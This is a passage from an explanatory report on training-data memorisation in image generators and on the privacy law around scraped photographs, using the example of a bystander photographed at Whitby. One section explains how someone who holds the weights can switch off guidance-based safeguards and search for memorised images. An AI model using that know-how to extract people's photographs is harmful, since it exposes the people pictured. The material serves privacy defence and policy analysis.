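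Before training, a developer can remove near-duplicates by keeping only one picture from each group with very similar embeddings. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect by removing 5,275 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures and training again. The number of pictures they could extract from about a million outputs fell from 1,280 to 986, a drop of 23%.

That is a modest gain, though CIFAR-10 contains far less extreme duplication than a web-scale dataset. According to Zhao and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on deduplicated data, makes far fewer exact copies than version 1.4, although Kim and No's objection about padding applies to that comparison too. Template copies are still common in version 2.0, probably because a program that compares whole images treats two T-shirts with different designs as different pictures and keeps both. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from their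 experiments with unique data that deduplication provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. It is still worth doing, because it takes few resources and deals with the images at greatest risk.

The developer can also weaken the link between a picture and one exact caption. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that prepares several versions of each caption and picks one at random at each training step. In the Whitby example, the model might train sometimes on "a woman sitting on a harbour wall" and sometimes on "a seaside town in summer". According to the paper, its copy rates, measured on a sample of 10,000 LAION pictures, probably understate how often copying happens in practice. Support for varying captions comes more from the evidence about trigger words than from any measured reduction in copying by a large generator.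 Replacing names has a separate benefit, because a model trained without names next to faces has no direct way to learn the connection.

### Stopping training early

The work of Bonnaire and colleagues suggests a practical rule for when to stop training. The developer keeps some photographs out of training and regularly compares the model's loss on these with its loss on the training photographs. At first the two losses are almost identical. When the training loss keeps falling and the other starts to rise, the model has begun to fit individual photographs. In the experiments, this gap opened some time before copies appeared, so a developer who stops training when the gap opens and keeps the last version from before it should have a model that makes good, original pictures.

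A developer who watches only Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual measure of image quality, could train a model well into memorisation without noticing. FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower scores are better. Marion and Wu calculated it against the training pictures and against unseen pictures, and found almost no difference between the two scores, even as the model went from making new pictures to making copies.

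It also matters when in training the developer saves the model. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that just before a model starts copying, it goes through a phase of overproducing common features. In their artificial data, the model also reproduced fragments of training items before whole ones. A developer who saves the model only occasionally may choose a version that is already in that phase.

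Early stopping only postpones memorisation, as Kothandaraman and Pytlarz (2025) point out in *Beyond Memorization*, but when the training set is large, a long enough delay is all the developer needs. Duplicates are a more serious problem. A few hundred heavily repeated photographs barely affect the average loss over millions, so the model could memorise them while the training and held-out losses remain close. Early stopping therefore works best after deduplication, and it offers little to someone training on a handful of portraits.

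### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single picture can influence the trained model. Let $M$ be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ by one picture. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $O$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

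A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The term $\delta$ allows for a small probability that the $\varepsilon$ limit fails.

Leaving $\delta$ aside, including a picture in the training set can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely at $\varepsilon=1$, and at most about 22,000 times as likely at $\varepsilon=10$. Suppose an attacker believes there is a 1% chance that the Whitby photograph was in a training set, and then studies the model. At $\varepsilon=1$, nothing the attacker finds can justify raising that estimate above 2.7%. At $\varepsilon=10$, the estimate could in principle rise to 99.6%. Real attacks usually achieve much less than the formula permits, but at $\varepsilon=10$ her privacy depends on the attacks being weak rather than on the guarantee.

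The guarantee also covers one picture at a time. If the woman appears in ten training photographs and the model has $\varepsilon=1$ for each picture, the guarantee for all ten together is only $\varepsilon=10$. Near-duplicates weaken the protection in the same way.

To train a model privately, developers change how each picture affects the parameters. A picture's gradient $g_i$ is the direction and size of the adjustment that would reduce the loss on that picture. Ordinary training averages the gradients over a batch of pictures. Private training first shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, then adds random noise to the total:

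$$g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|/C)}+C\sigma z\right)$$

Here $B$ is the expected batch size, $z$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. If $C$ is 1, a photograph whose gradient has length 50 keeps only a fiftieth of its influence. The noise then hides whether the photograph was in the batch. The model can still learn patterns that many photographs share, because their gradients point the same way and add up.

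The noise reaches every parameter in training, which is a problem for large models. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SAPF*, found that an earlier method for privately fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 collapsed on CIFAR-10, with an FID of 384. Their own method first measures, also privately, which parts of the network have large gradients, and trains only those parts, where noise is less likely to drown out the signal. To test usefulness, they trained a classifier on the generated pictures and measured its accuracy on real ones:

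| Private pictures | FID, ε = 1 | FID, ε = 10 | Accuracy, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.1 | 26.6 | 73.1% | 74.6% |
| CelebA faces | 25.0 | 23.6 | 84.2% | 90.2% |
| Retinal scans | 85.4 | 77.9 | 44.6% | 46.2% |
| Tissue samples | 139.0 | 145.0 | 72.5% | 79.9% |

Fine-tuning without privacy gave an FID of 12.9 and an accuracy of 82.4% on CIFAR-10, so privacy at $\varepsilon=10$ roughly doubled the FID and lowered accuracy by about eight points. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 10 to 1 did surprisingly little further damage on CIFAR-10, but made results six points worse on faces. Because $\varepsilon=10$ guarantees so little, a developer using this method has a good case for choosing $\varepsilon=1$.

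Other recent results suggest that private training similarly worsens the look of the pictures. In *From Easy to Hard++* (2026), training at $\varepsilon=10$ rather than without noise raised the FID from 1.1 to 2.5 on one data set and from 6.6 to 20.3 on another, while classifier accuracy fell by at most 2.9 points across the four data sets tested. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) lists FID scores between 14.3 and 25.3 for three earlier methods on small CelebA faces at $\varepsilon=10$. Scores from different data sets and picture sizes are not comparable, but in the two studies that also trained without noise, private training harmed the look of the pictures more than their usefulness for training a classifier.

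The guarantee in Gong and colleagues' experiments covers only the pictures used for fine-tuning. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on LAION pictures without this protection, and the researchers acknowledge that those pictures might overlap with their "private" ones. The overlap is especially likely for celebrity faces. A hospital that fine-tunes on unpublished scans gets the protection it expects, but the photograph of the woman at Whitby came from a public blog and may already be in the base model's unprotected training data.

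### Steering away from a stored image

A company that uses somebody else's model cannot change how its developer trained it, but can intervene when the model generates a picture. Most methods build on guidance, the standard way of making a picture follow its prompt. At each step the network makes one guess at the noise with an empty prompt, $\epsilon_\varnothing$, and one with the user's prompt, $\epsilon_p$. The program then exaggerates the difference by a factor $s$:

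$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

According to Zhao and colleagues, Yuxin Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that this difference is abnormally large for memorised prompts. A service can therefore detect a likely copy by measuring the difference during generation, without access to the training set.

Zhao and colleagues' own method, GUARD, looks for spikes in attention. It flags any text position whose peak attention is well above the average for that prompt, for example by more than three standard deviations. The network then makes a third guess, $\epsilon_+$, with less attention to the flagged positions. The program steers towards this guess and away from the one that would lead to the stored image:

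$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s(\epsilon_+-\epsilon_\varnothing)-r(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The number $r$ sets how strongly it pushes away. If the program finds no spikes, $\epsilon_+$ equals $\epsilon_p$, and the formula becomes ordinary guidance with strength $s-r$.

For their main test of GUARD, the researchers kept only prompts with strong copying, where the similarity score started above 0.7:

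| Model and type of copy | Similarity before | Similarity after | CLIP score before | CLIP score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, whole images | 0.875 | 0.079 | 0.346 | 0.266 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, templates | 0.776 | 0.517 | 0.219 | 0.186 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, templates | 0.735 | 0.193 | 0.215 | 0.183 |

GUARD almost eliminates whole-image copies, but its pictures match the prompt noticeably less well. It does much worse on templates in version 1.4, where its average score is still above 0.5, the level at which Kim and No count an output as a copy. An older method that adjusts the starting noise did slightly better there, averaging 0.479. These averages can hide an occasional copy.

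*Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to keep more of what the user asked for. During the first 5 of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4, it spreads attention from each text position to its neighbours, which breaks up spikes in attention. Throughout generation, it also doubles the weight on the prompt's words and cuts the weight on padding to a tenth. The method needs no extra predictions from the network.

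On 500 memorised prompts, one setting reduced average similarity to 0.227 with a CLIP score of 0.273. The method that adjusts the starting noise reached the same similarity with a CLIP score of 0.265. These results do not show whether the new method is better than GUARD, because Joo and colleagues included weakly memorised prompts that Zhao and colleagues left out of their main test. The new method also reduced template copying in DeepFloyd IF, a generator with a different text encoder, without retuning.

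In one of their examples, the training photograph shows a performer playing a guitar, and the treated model draws the performer holding a microphone. That change may be enough to protect the photographer's copyright, but it protects the performer less, because the model still produces their likeness on request.

### An attacker who holds the weights

Anyone can download Stable Diffusion's weights, the numbers that training produced, and run them with their own code. They can then disable GUARD by going back to the ordinary guidance formula, undo Kim and No's repair by restoring the old padding, or leave out Lian and colleagues' treatment of attention heads. None of these methods changes the weights, and Zhao and colleagues accept that memorised information may remain in them. For a published model, steering mainly protects ordinary users from receiving a stranger's photograph by accident.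 It is more useful on a closed service, where users cannot switch it off, although Kothandaraman and Pytlarz warn that carefully written prompts may still get around such safeguards.

Deduplication and varied captions affect what the model learns, so an attacker cannot switch them off. The model may still memorise some photographs, and neither measure limits how long someone can search for them. A person with the weights can try millions of prompts, or use a method such as cyclic denoising that needs no prompt.

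Early stopping also resists attack fairly well. An attacker could resume training to make the model memorise the training photographs, but would need the originals. If the developer stopped while the losses on training and unseen photographs were still equal, a membership test based on loss gives little evidence of whether a typical photograph was in the training set, though heavily duplicated photographs remain exposed.

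Of these remedies, only differential privacy offers a guarantee against an attacker who has the weights. The guarantee applies to the trained model itself, so it holds for anything the attacker later computes from the model without the private pictures, including further fine-tuning and any number of generated images. But if Stable Diffusion is privately fine-tuned, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning pictures, and the attacker can still extract LAION photographs that the base model memorised.

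Developers can also try to remove a memorised image from a trained model's weights by pruning or unlearning, which matters most when somebody asks for deletion. Developers who plan to publish a model should test whether it reproduces training images with all generation safeguards switched off, because that is how an attacker will run it.

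## When the law allows training on photographs of people

Suppose a developer in Berlin has downloaded several million pictures from one of LAION's tables, including the one of the woman at Whitby, and plans to train an image generator on them. Under the GDPR, the developer must first determine whether the pictures are personal data, which legal ground permits their use, and whether they reveal traits that the law treats as sensitive. After training, the developer must also determine whether the model contains personal data, because the GDPR would then cover the model too.

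### Whether the pictures are personal data

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The draft lists pictures, along with names and contact details, as data that directly identify a person. The EDPB took comments until 30 October, so the final wording may differ.

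Under the draft, an organisation that scrapes a data set, such as LAION, and a developer that later trains on it are in principle each responsible for their own use of the data. They share responsibility if they planned the work together. A developer outside Europe may also have to comply because, as Hong and colleagues explain, the GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour.

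Blurring the faces is unlikely to exempt the pictures from the law. Data is anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used, and Hong and colleagues argue that CommonPool's blurring falls short because it misses many faces and leaves names in captions. The software vendor Secure Privacy reports in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for generative AI* that separate draft guidelines on anonymisation set out a test of whether anyone could single out a record, link it to other data or infer something about the person. The Whitby woman's coat and the caption could identify her even after blurring. The blur may still help the developer later, when its interests are weighed against hers under the law.

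### The three conditions for legitimate interest

The GDPR offers six legal grounds for processing personal data and ranks none above the others. Consent is impractical when a developer cannot contact the people pictured, so private developers usually rely on "legitimate interest", under Article 6(1)(f). The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adopted in final form on 10 November, set three conditions. The developer must have a legitimate interest, must need the personal data to pursue it, and must not override the interests and rights of the people concerned. The developer should assess and document all three before starting.

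The first condition is fairly easy to meet. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Building an image generator for illustrators would probably qualify, but collecting faces in case they become useful would not.

Necessity may be hard to prove, because the developer has to show that no less intrusive method would reasonably work as well. When Yang and colleagues blurred the faces in ImageNet, average accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, so the developer of a general image classifier would struggle to explain why it needs recognisable faces. The developer of an image generator has a better argument, since a model trained only on blurred faces may learn to draw blurred faces. It would still have to consider using fewer faces, synthetic ones, or photographs of people who agreed to take part. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about the résumés in CommonPool, which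 a general image model hardly needs.

The EDPB recommends setting precise collection criteria in advance. It also recommends excluding sites used mainly by children and sites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through a CAPTCHA or a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may copy. CommonPool does badly on this last point. Common Crawl follows robots.txt, but CommonPool uses its archives from 2014 to 2022, before many sites began to restrict AI crawlers. Hong and colleagues found that the download script checked for refusals attached to individual images but not for those covering a whole site.

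### Weighing the interests of a bystander

The third condition, the balancing test, depends on the circumstances. The Whitby photograph favours the developer because it shows an ordinary scene and is on an open web page. A general model is also unlikely to reproduce the photograph if it appears only once among hundreds of millions of pictures.

Several other factors favour the woman. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) tells regulators to consider people's reasonable expectations, including whether they have any relationship with the developer and know that their data is online. She has no relationship with the developer and probably does not know about the blog. The law firm SKW Schwarz adds that the scraping guidelines give weight to people's control over their data and to the chilling effect of feeling watched.

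Expectations can change, and Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* notes that the EDPB takes account of growing public awareness of generative AI. This awareness may count against someone who posts a selfie in 2026, but the woman posted nothing, and the picture dates from 2019, before image generators were in common use.

Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* explains that robots.txt files and login walls also count as evidence of what people expect. They are poor evidence of what a bystander in a photograph expects, because the blog's owner, not the bystander, decides whether to add them.

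A developer can strengthen its legal position by adding safeguards, such as an opt-out tool, a public list of scraped sites or measures against memorisation. Under Opinion 28/2024, measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as extra mitigation. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects to counting output filters as mitigation because they hide personal data while leaving it in the model's weights. The objection is convincing for a published model, since anyone with the weights can remove the filter. It is weaker for a closed service, where a good filter makes it less likely that anyone will see a memorised photograph. Removing duplicates before training avoids the objection because it changes what the model learns.

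Under the guidelines, the result depends on the facts of each case. A developer would have a good argument that the training was lawful if it blurred the person's face, stripped the place and date from the caption, removed duplicates and deleted the pictures soon after training. The argument would be much weaker if the developer kept the photograph and caption as scraped and then published the weights.

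The developer must also tell people what it is doing. It may skip individual notices if they would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it must then publish the information. In the EDPB's examples, a developer must individually notify 5,000 forum members whose recent data it collected and whose names and email addresses it holds, but not the people who wrote a huge collection of posts going back 20 years, whom it cannot easily contact. LAION posted a general notice with an email address for removal requests, according to Hong and colleagues. The EDPB also recommends a searchable list of scraped web addresses, but the woman could use one only if she knew the blog's address.

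### Pictures that reveal sensitive traits

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. These include data that reveal health, religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. An ordinary photograph is not biometric data, but it may reveal other special category data, for example if it shows a woman leaving a cancer clinic or its caption names her religion. A developer relying on legitimate interest to train on such a picture also needs an Article 9 exception.

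Hong and colleagues find few legal exceptions that would allow training on photographs of people. One requires explicit consent, which a developer cannot obtain from everyone in a scraped data set. Another covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but not pictures of them that somebody else posted. The research exception requires safeguards and a basis in EU or national law, and a company training a commercial product probably cannot use it.

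In *GC and Others* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB considers that this reasoning may extend to sensitive data that a scraper collects incidentally, provided the developer takes steps to prevent both its collection and its spread. A developer who filtered out medical sites but missed a few pictures of hospital patients might be able to use this argument, but one who searched for such pictures could not.

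The comparison with search engines works better before training, when the developer can still delete a picture. A search engine can remove a link when someone complains, but a developer cannot easily remove one photograph's influence from a trained model.

### Whether the finished model contains personal data

In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, rejects a general answer. Regulators must decide case by case, and a model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

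- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model; and
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether intentionally or not.

Both must take account of "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. The developer has to document the evidence, which can include steps to limit personal data in the training set and tests of the model's resistance to attack.

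The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", and the extraction results show why one would be hard to choose. Carlini and colleagues recovered 107 images from Stable Diffusion, or fewer than one for every million training images. The likelihood looks tiny on average, but it was much higher for the people in those 107 images, because a single caption could repeatedly produce the same picture. A low average does not satisfy the standard if it protects each individual, as the wording about "individuals whose personal data were used" suggests.

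Copies that appear by accident also count, such as the shop model's face that Yarkoni and colleagues obtained by asking for an image of a T-shirt. The standard may also cover images that are not copies. Extraction tests do not flag a newly generated portrait of Barack Obama, but a recognisable likeness of a named person arguably still gives the user personal data about him. A developer who tests only for copied photographs may therefore miss other outputs that the standard covers.

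A model may not be anonymous even if a test on a random sample of its training images finds no copies, because the test can miss rare ones. How a developer releases the model also matters, because people who have the weights can use attacks that a closed service would block.

On this evidence, it would be difficult to call Stable Diffusion 1.4 or a DreamBooth model of a private person anonymous. The case is stronger for a model trained entirely with strong differential privacy, at least with respect to its training photographs.

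The answer also affects what happens if the training was unlawful:

- **The same company uses a model that contains personal data.** Regulators decide case by case how far the original breach makes the later use unlawful.
- **Another company uses such a model.** It should have checked where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach. Riskier uses call for more thorough checks.
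- **The developer has made the model anonymous.** If running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not cover that use, and the earlier breach should not affect it.

The last rule gives developers a reason to prevent memorisation, but it could let a company keep the benefit of unlawful training. Regulators can still penalise the original breach.

### Copies under copyright law

Courts in copyright cases have disagreed on a similar question, whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, in November 2025, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because the model did not store the photographs it was trained on. A week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held that a language model's parameters did contain copies of memorised song lyrics. Both were first-instance judgments. The London finding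 is hard to reconcile with the photographs that researchers have extracted from Stable Diffusion, although such copies are rare.

Neither judgment settles whether a model contains personal data. Copyright protects the photographer's work, whereas data protection covers information about the person in the picture. Either can apply without the other. For example, a generated portrait that copies no photograph may raise no copyright problem and still be personal data.

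### The proposed change to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed changing these rules in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the Commission wanted the GDPR to recognise AI development and operation as a potential legitimate interest. Developers would still have to meet the necessity and balancing tests, and people would gain an unconditional right to object. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data.

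The Council, which represents the member states, changed its position more than once. In March 2026 Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies (Council of the EU, *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, 2026). In April the member states opposed the new AI article (Agence Europe, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*). Denmark then complained that little simplification remained for AI (Council of the EU, *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text*, 2026).

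The Council's negotiating position, agreed on 21 October, restores the article in a new form, as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that it would let developers use personal data to develop and operate AI without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest. Many developers already rely on legitimate interest, but its use for AI training is disputed, and the article would write it into law.

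The Council would allow sensitive data in training sets only if it remained there incidentally, so developers could not collect it deliberately. Developers who found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

The Council's position leaves the definition of personal data unchanged. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states opposed the Commission's version from February. The EDPB also objected, as did the EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who warned that it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". But the Council added a rule that data with the identifying details replaced would not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it. This would help little with photographs, because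 removing a name from a caption leaves the face in the picture.

Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council presidency, said that the package would reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation while preserving existing policy goals. The privacy group noyb, led by Max Schrems, calls it a "digital expropriation". In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that AI companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over those of people who have never been their customers, and even when the data is decades old. It expects the largest American technology companies to benefit most, since they hold the most data.

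Cornelißen and noyb disagree about whether the balancing test still applies. Cornelißen thinks it does, because the new article refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains the test. On that reading, the interests of the woman at Whitby could still outweigh the developer's. If noyb is right, the legislature would in effect have decided the balance in advance.

noyb has a stronger case when it says that the Council's safeguards add nothing, because they mostly refer to duties and rights that already exist. One of these is the right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR, which generally requires people to give reasons relating to their own situation and lets a company refuse on compelling grounds. The Commission's unconditional right would have protected people better.

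CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from a Brussels research centre, criticised the Commission's proposal for not defining the "operation" of AI, which the Council's article also covers. A company could argue that the term includes almost anything it does with an AI product.

None of this is law yet. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reported that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October. The member states were not unanimous either. noyb describes the AI article as having Germany's support, but Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package. These accounts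 may be compatible, because the German objections Rudl describes concern cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

### Public information in American state law

In the United States, the rules depend partly on state privacy laws, which generally do not require companies to have a legal ground for collecting ordinary personal data. Hong and colleagues examine the laws of California and Oregon, which both exclude "publicly available" information from their definition of personal data. These laws do not protect photographs that fall within the exclusion.

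California's exclusion covers government records, widely distributed media, and information that a business has "a reasonable basis to believe" the person lawfully made public. Oregon's is similar. A news photograph would probably qualify in both states, and so might a picture on someone's own public Instagram profile. Photographs in a leaked database would not qualify, even if anyone could download them.

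Hong and colleagues argue that a scraped data set cannot meet the "reasonable basis" standard as a whole. A crawler copies billions of pages without anyone checking who posted a picture or for what audience, so a company using the results has no grounds for a belief about any particular picture. One website that supplied 0.4% of their CommonPool sample now shows visitors a login screen, and the researchers could not tell whether it did when the crawler visited. They want policymakers to stop treating information as public just because a crawler can reach it.

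A company could reply that the laws do not require it to check every picture, and that most people who post on an open page intend to make the material public. This defence is reasonable for pictures that people post of themselves, but weaker for pictures of bystanders. If the woman at Whitby lived in California, a developer could hardly believe that she had published a picture on a stranger's blog, and would have to argue that the blog was widely distributed media or that another part of the exclusion applied.

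Oregon requires consent before a company uses any child's personal data, and Hong and colleagues argue that this applies even if the data came from a public website. But they also explain that Oregon's law excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal data, so a company might claim that it doesn't need consent to use publicly available pictures of children.

### A ban on intimate images made without consent

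A developer with a lawful training set still faces limits on what its generator may produce. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudifier" apps, which undress people in photographs. A separate ban covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that these rules come from a different part of the Digital Omnibus, which became law in July.

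The bans cover systems designed to make such images. They also cover general-purpose generators if users could foreseeably and repeatedly make such images because the system lacks "reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards".

The rule applies to what a system can produce, so it protects a victim whose picture a user uploads as well as one whose likeness the model learned in training. Closed services can check both the uploaded picture and the result. Publishers of downloadable models face a harder problem, because users can switch off a filter that is separate from the model. Regulators will have to decide whether such a filter counts as an effective safeguard.

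## Answering a request to delete someone's photographs

Suppose a friend recognises the woman at Whitby in the blog photograph and sends her the link. She wants the picture gone, but by now it may have reached seven kinds of place, each under different control:

| Place | Who can act | What deletion there achieves |
|---|---|---|
| The blog | The man who posted the picture, or the company that hosts his blog | Visitors and later downloaders no longer find it |
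| The web archive | The archive's operator | The archive loses the page's code, including the picture's address and caption |
| The address table | The table's publisher and the site that distributes it | New users of the table do not get the row |
| Downloaded copies | Each developer who made one | That developer's next model does not train on the picture |
| The model | Its developer | Nothing changes unless the developer also retrains or alters the model |
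| Models built on that model | Everyone who made one | A repair to the original model does not reach them |
| A face-search index | The company that runs it | Searches stop returning the picture, at least until the company collects it again |

She should start with the blog, because deleting the picture there prevents new copies. But before the man deletes it, she should save the picture and its web address, since she will need them to find it elsewhere.

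### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their personal data erased on any of several grounds. Three are relevant to a scraped photograph: the organisation no longer needs it, the organisation used it unlawfully, or the person has objected and the organisation has no overriding reason to keep using it. The first may be the easiest to argue, because a developer that has finished training may no longer need its downloaded copy.

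The right to object under Article 21 applies when a developer relies on legitimate interest. The woman can object for a reason relating to her own situation, such as the caption revealing her movements to a former partner. The developer must then stop using the picture unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh her interests, or needs the picture for a legal claim.

Under Article 12 of the EU's GDPR, an organisation must respond to a deletion request within one month. It can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, but it has to explain the delay within the first month. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and tell the person that they can complain to a regulator or go to court. It cannot normally charge a fee, and it can ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who the person is. Britain's version of the GDPR gives people similar rights, and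 the EU version binds a developer in Berlin wherever the person making the request lives.

Article 17 has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations, legal claims and some public-interest purposes. It also exempts research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. LAION, which describes itself as a research organisation, would struggle to show that deleting one row out of 5.85 billion would have that effect. The blogger might rely on freedom of expression, though a stranger's face adds little to a post about his sister. He probably cannot claim the exemption for household activities, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003), under an earlier law, that it does not cover publishing on a website open to everyone.

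Article 19 also requires an organisation that erases data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the organisation made the data public, Article 17 requires it to take reasonable steps to tell others using the data that the person wants links and copies erased.

These duties achieve little once a table of addresses is public. Hong and colleagues point out that no tool tracks which developers trained on CommonPool, so the woman would have to write to each one. A publisher could instead maintain a list of removed rows for developers to check before training, but anyone who had kept the old table could use the list to find the pictures that people wanted hidden.

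### LAION's reply to a patient

In September 2022 an artist who goes by Lapine uploaded a recent photograph of herself to Have I Been Trained, a website for searching LAION-5B. According to Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022), the search found two pictures of her face that her surgeon had taken in 2013. She had authorised them only for private medical use. The surgeon died in 2018, and she suspected the pictures had left his practice after that.

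A friend asked on LAION's chat server how to get the photographs removed. Romain Beaumont, a LAION engineer, replied that the best way was to ask the website hosting them to stop. "We are not hosting any of these images," he wrote. When asked about the copy held by Stability AI, he suggested circulating a list of unwanted web addresses that developers could choose to block.

The advice to contact the host first was sensible, but it put the work on a patient whose pictures had apparently leaked, and following it would have left the row in LAION's table. LAION had a removal form, but Ars Technica reports that it was for Europeans and covered a photograph only if its metadata included a name. Lapine lived in California, and her name was not linked to the pictures.

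Article 17 can apply to a table of links even when its publisher doesn't host the pictures. LAION, whose tables held only links, accepted this in December 2023. After speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it announced that data on child abuse material had to be deleted immediately under that article.

LAION's present policy, set out in *Questions, answered*, is broader. It offers to remove a row if the address or picture shows the person making the request and LAION can verify the claim. The removal covers the data LAION controls and future releases, but not old releases shared through file-sharing networks. LAION also maintains that a name in a caption is not personal data if the picture does not show that person. That is doubtful under the EDPB's draft scraping guidelines, which treat a name as directly identifying.

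There is good evidence that LAION can remove pictures when asked. Human Rights Watch (2024) found pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the data set and later confirmed that the new release no longer included them. The organisation had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the data, or fewer than about 6,000 pictures, so pictures of many other children probably remain. However, an EU resident complained in *Legal issue(s)*, a post on the distribution site Hugging Face, that LAION had processed no GDPR removals in its repositories there in over a year. Nobody appears to have verified that complaint.

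It also matters which right a person invokes. When the German photographer Robert Kneschke asked LAION to remove his stock photographs, its lawyers demanded $1,000, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Dataset Demands Money from Photographer Who Requested Removal* (2023). He was asserting his rights as a photographer. Someone who appears in a picture should say explicitly that she is making a data protection request, which is normally free.

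### Opt-out tools and the people who never hear of them

Tools such as Have I Been Trained let people search a data set and mark pictures for removal. Hugging Face, which distributes CommonPool, has connected its site to a similar service from Spawning AI. Website owners can also add a robots.txt file, but it does not affect pages that crawlers have already copied.

The main objection to such tools is that people must first suspect that a data set includes them. Someone who posted a résumé years ago has little reason to suspect this, and a bystander may not know that the picture exists. Hong and colleagues apply here the legal scholar Daniel Solove's criticism of "privacy self-management", the idea that people can protect themselves by reading notices and making choices.

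Opt-out tools still help people who have a reason to look, and campaigners can search on behalf of those who don't, as Human Rights Watch did for the children. But both need a data set that outsiders can search, and Human Rights Watch notes that nobody outside the companies can examine privately held ones. This secrecy can prevent people from discovering that they have something to object to, although opening a data set also exposes them to anyone who searches it.

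A regulator could require developers to search for images likely to cause problems, such as medical photographs and identity documents, and delete them without waiting for a request. That would have helped Lapine, but it would do less for the woman at Whitby, because no filter can detect that she objects to being in an ordinary seaside picture.

### California's deletion platform

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to have larger for-profit businesses delete their data. A business has 45 days to respond and can extend this by another 45. It must pass the request to its service providers and any companies it sold or shared the data with, unless that is impossible or disproportionately difficult. Exceptions to the right include free speech, security and legal obligations.

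Hong and colleagues suggest that Californians could use this right against a business that holds their scraped photographs, but the statute may not allow it. It covers information that a business collected "from the consumer", and a scraper collects photographs from a website. The exclusion for publicly available information may also apply.

A separate law, the Delete Act, covers data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. It created the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which sends a single deletion request to every registered broker. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to process these requests at least once every 45 days, according to *Delete your data* from CalPrivacy, California's privacy regulator.

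More than 550,000 Californians had signed up for DROP by early October, and over 650 brokers were registered, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). Of the people who signed up, 99% had data deleted by at least one broker and 70% by 100 or more. These figures depend on what the brokers report, and brokers can mark a record as exempt, for example because it is publicly available.

DROP works well for records that contain contact details but badly for photographs. The platform converts a person's name, email address and phone number into scrambled codes called hashes. Each broker hashes its own records in the same way and looks for identical codes. A photograph of an unnamed woman on a harbour wall has none of these details attached, so a broker holding it would find no match.

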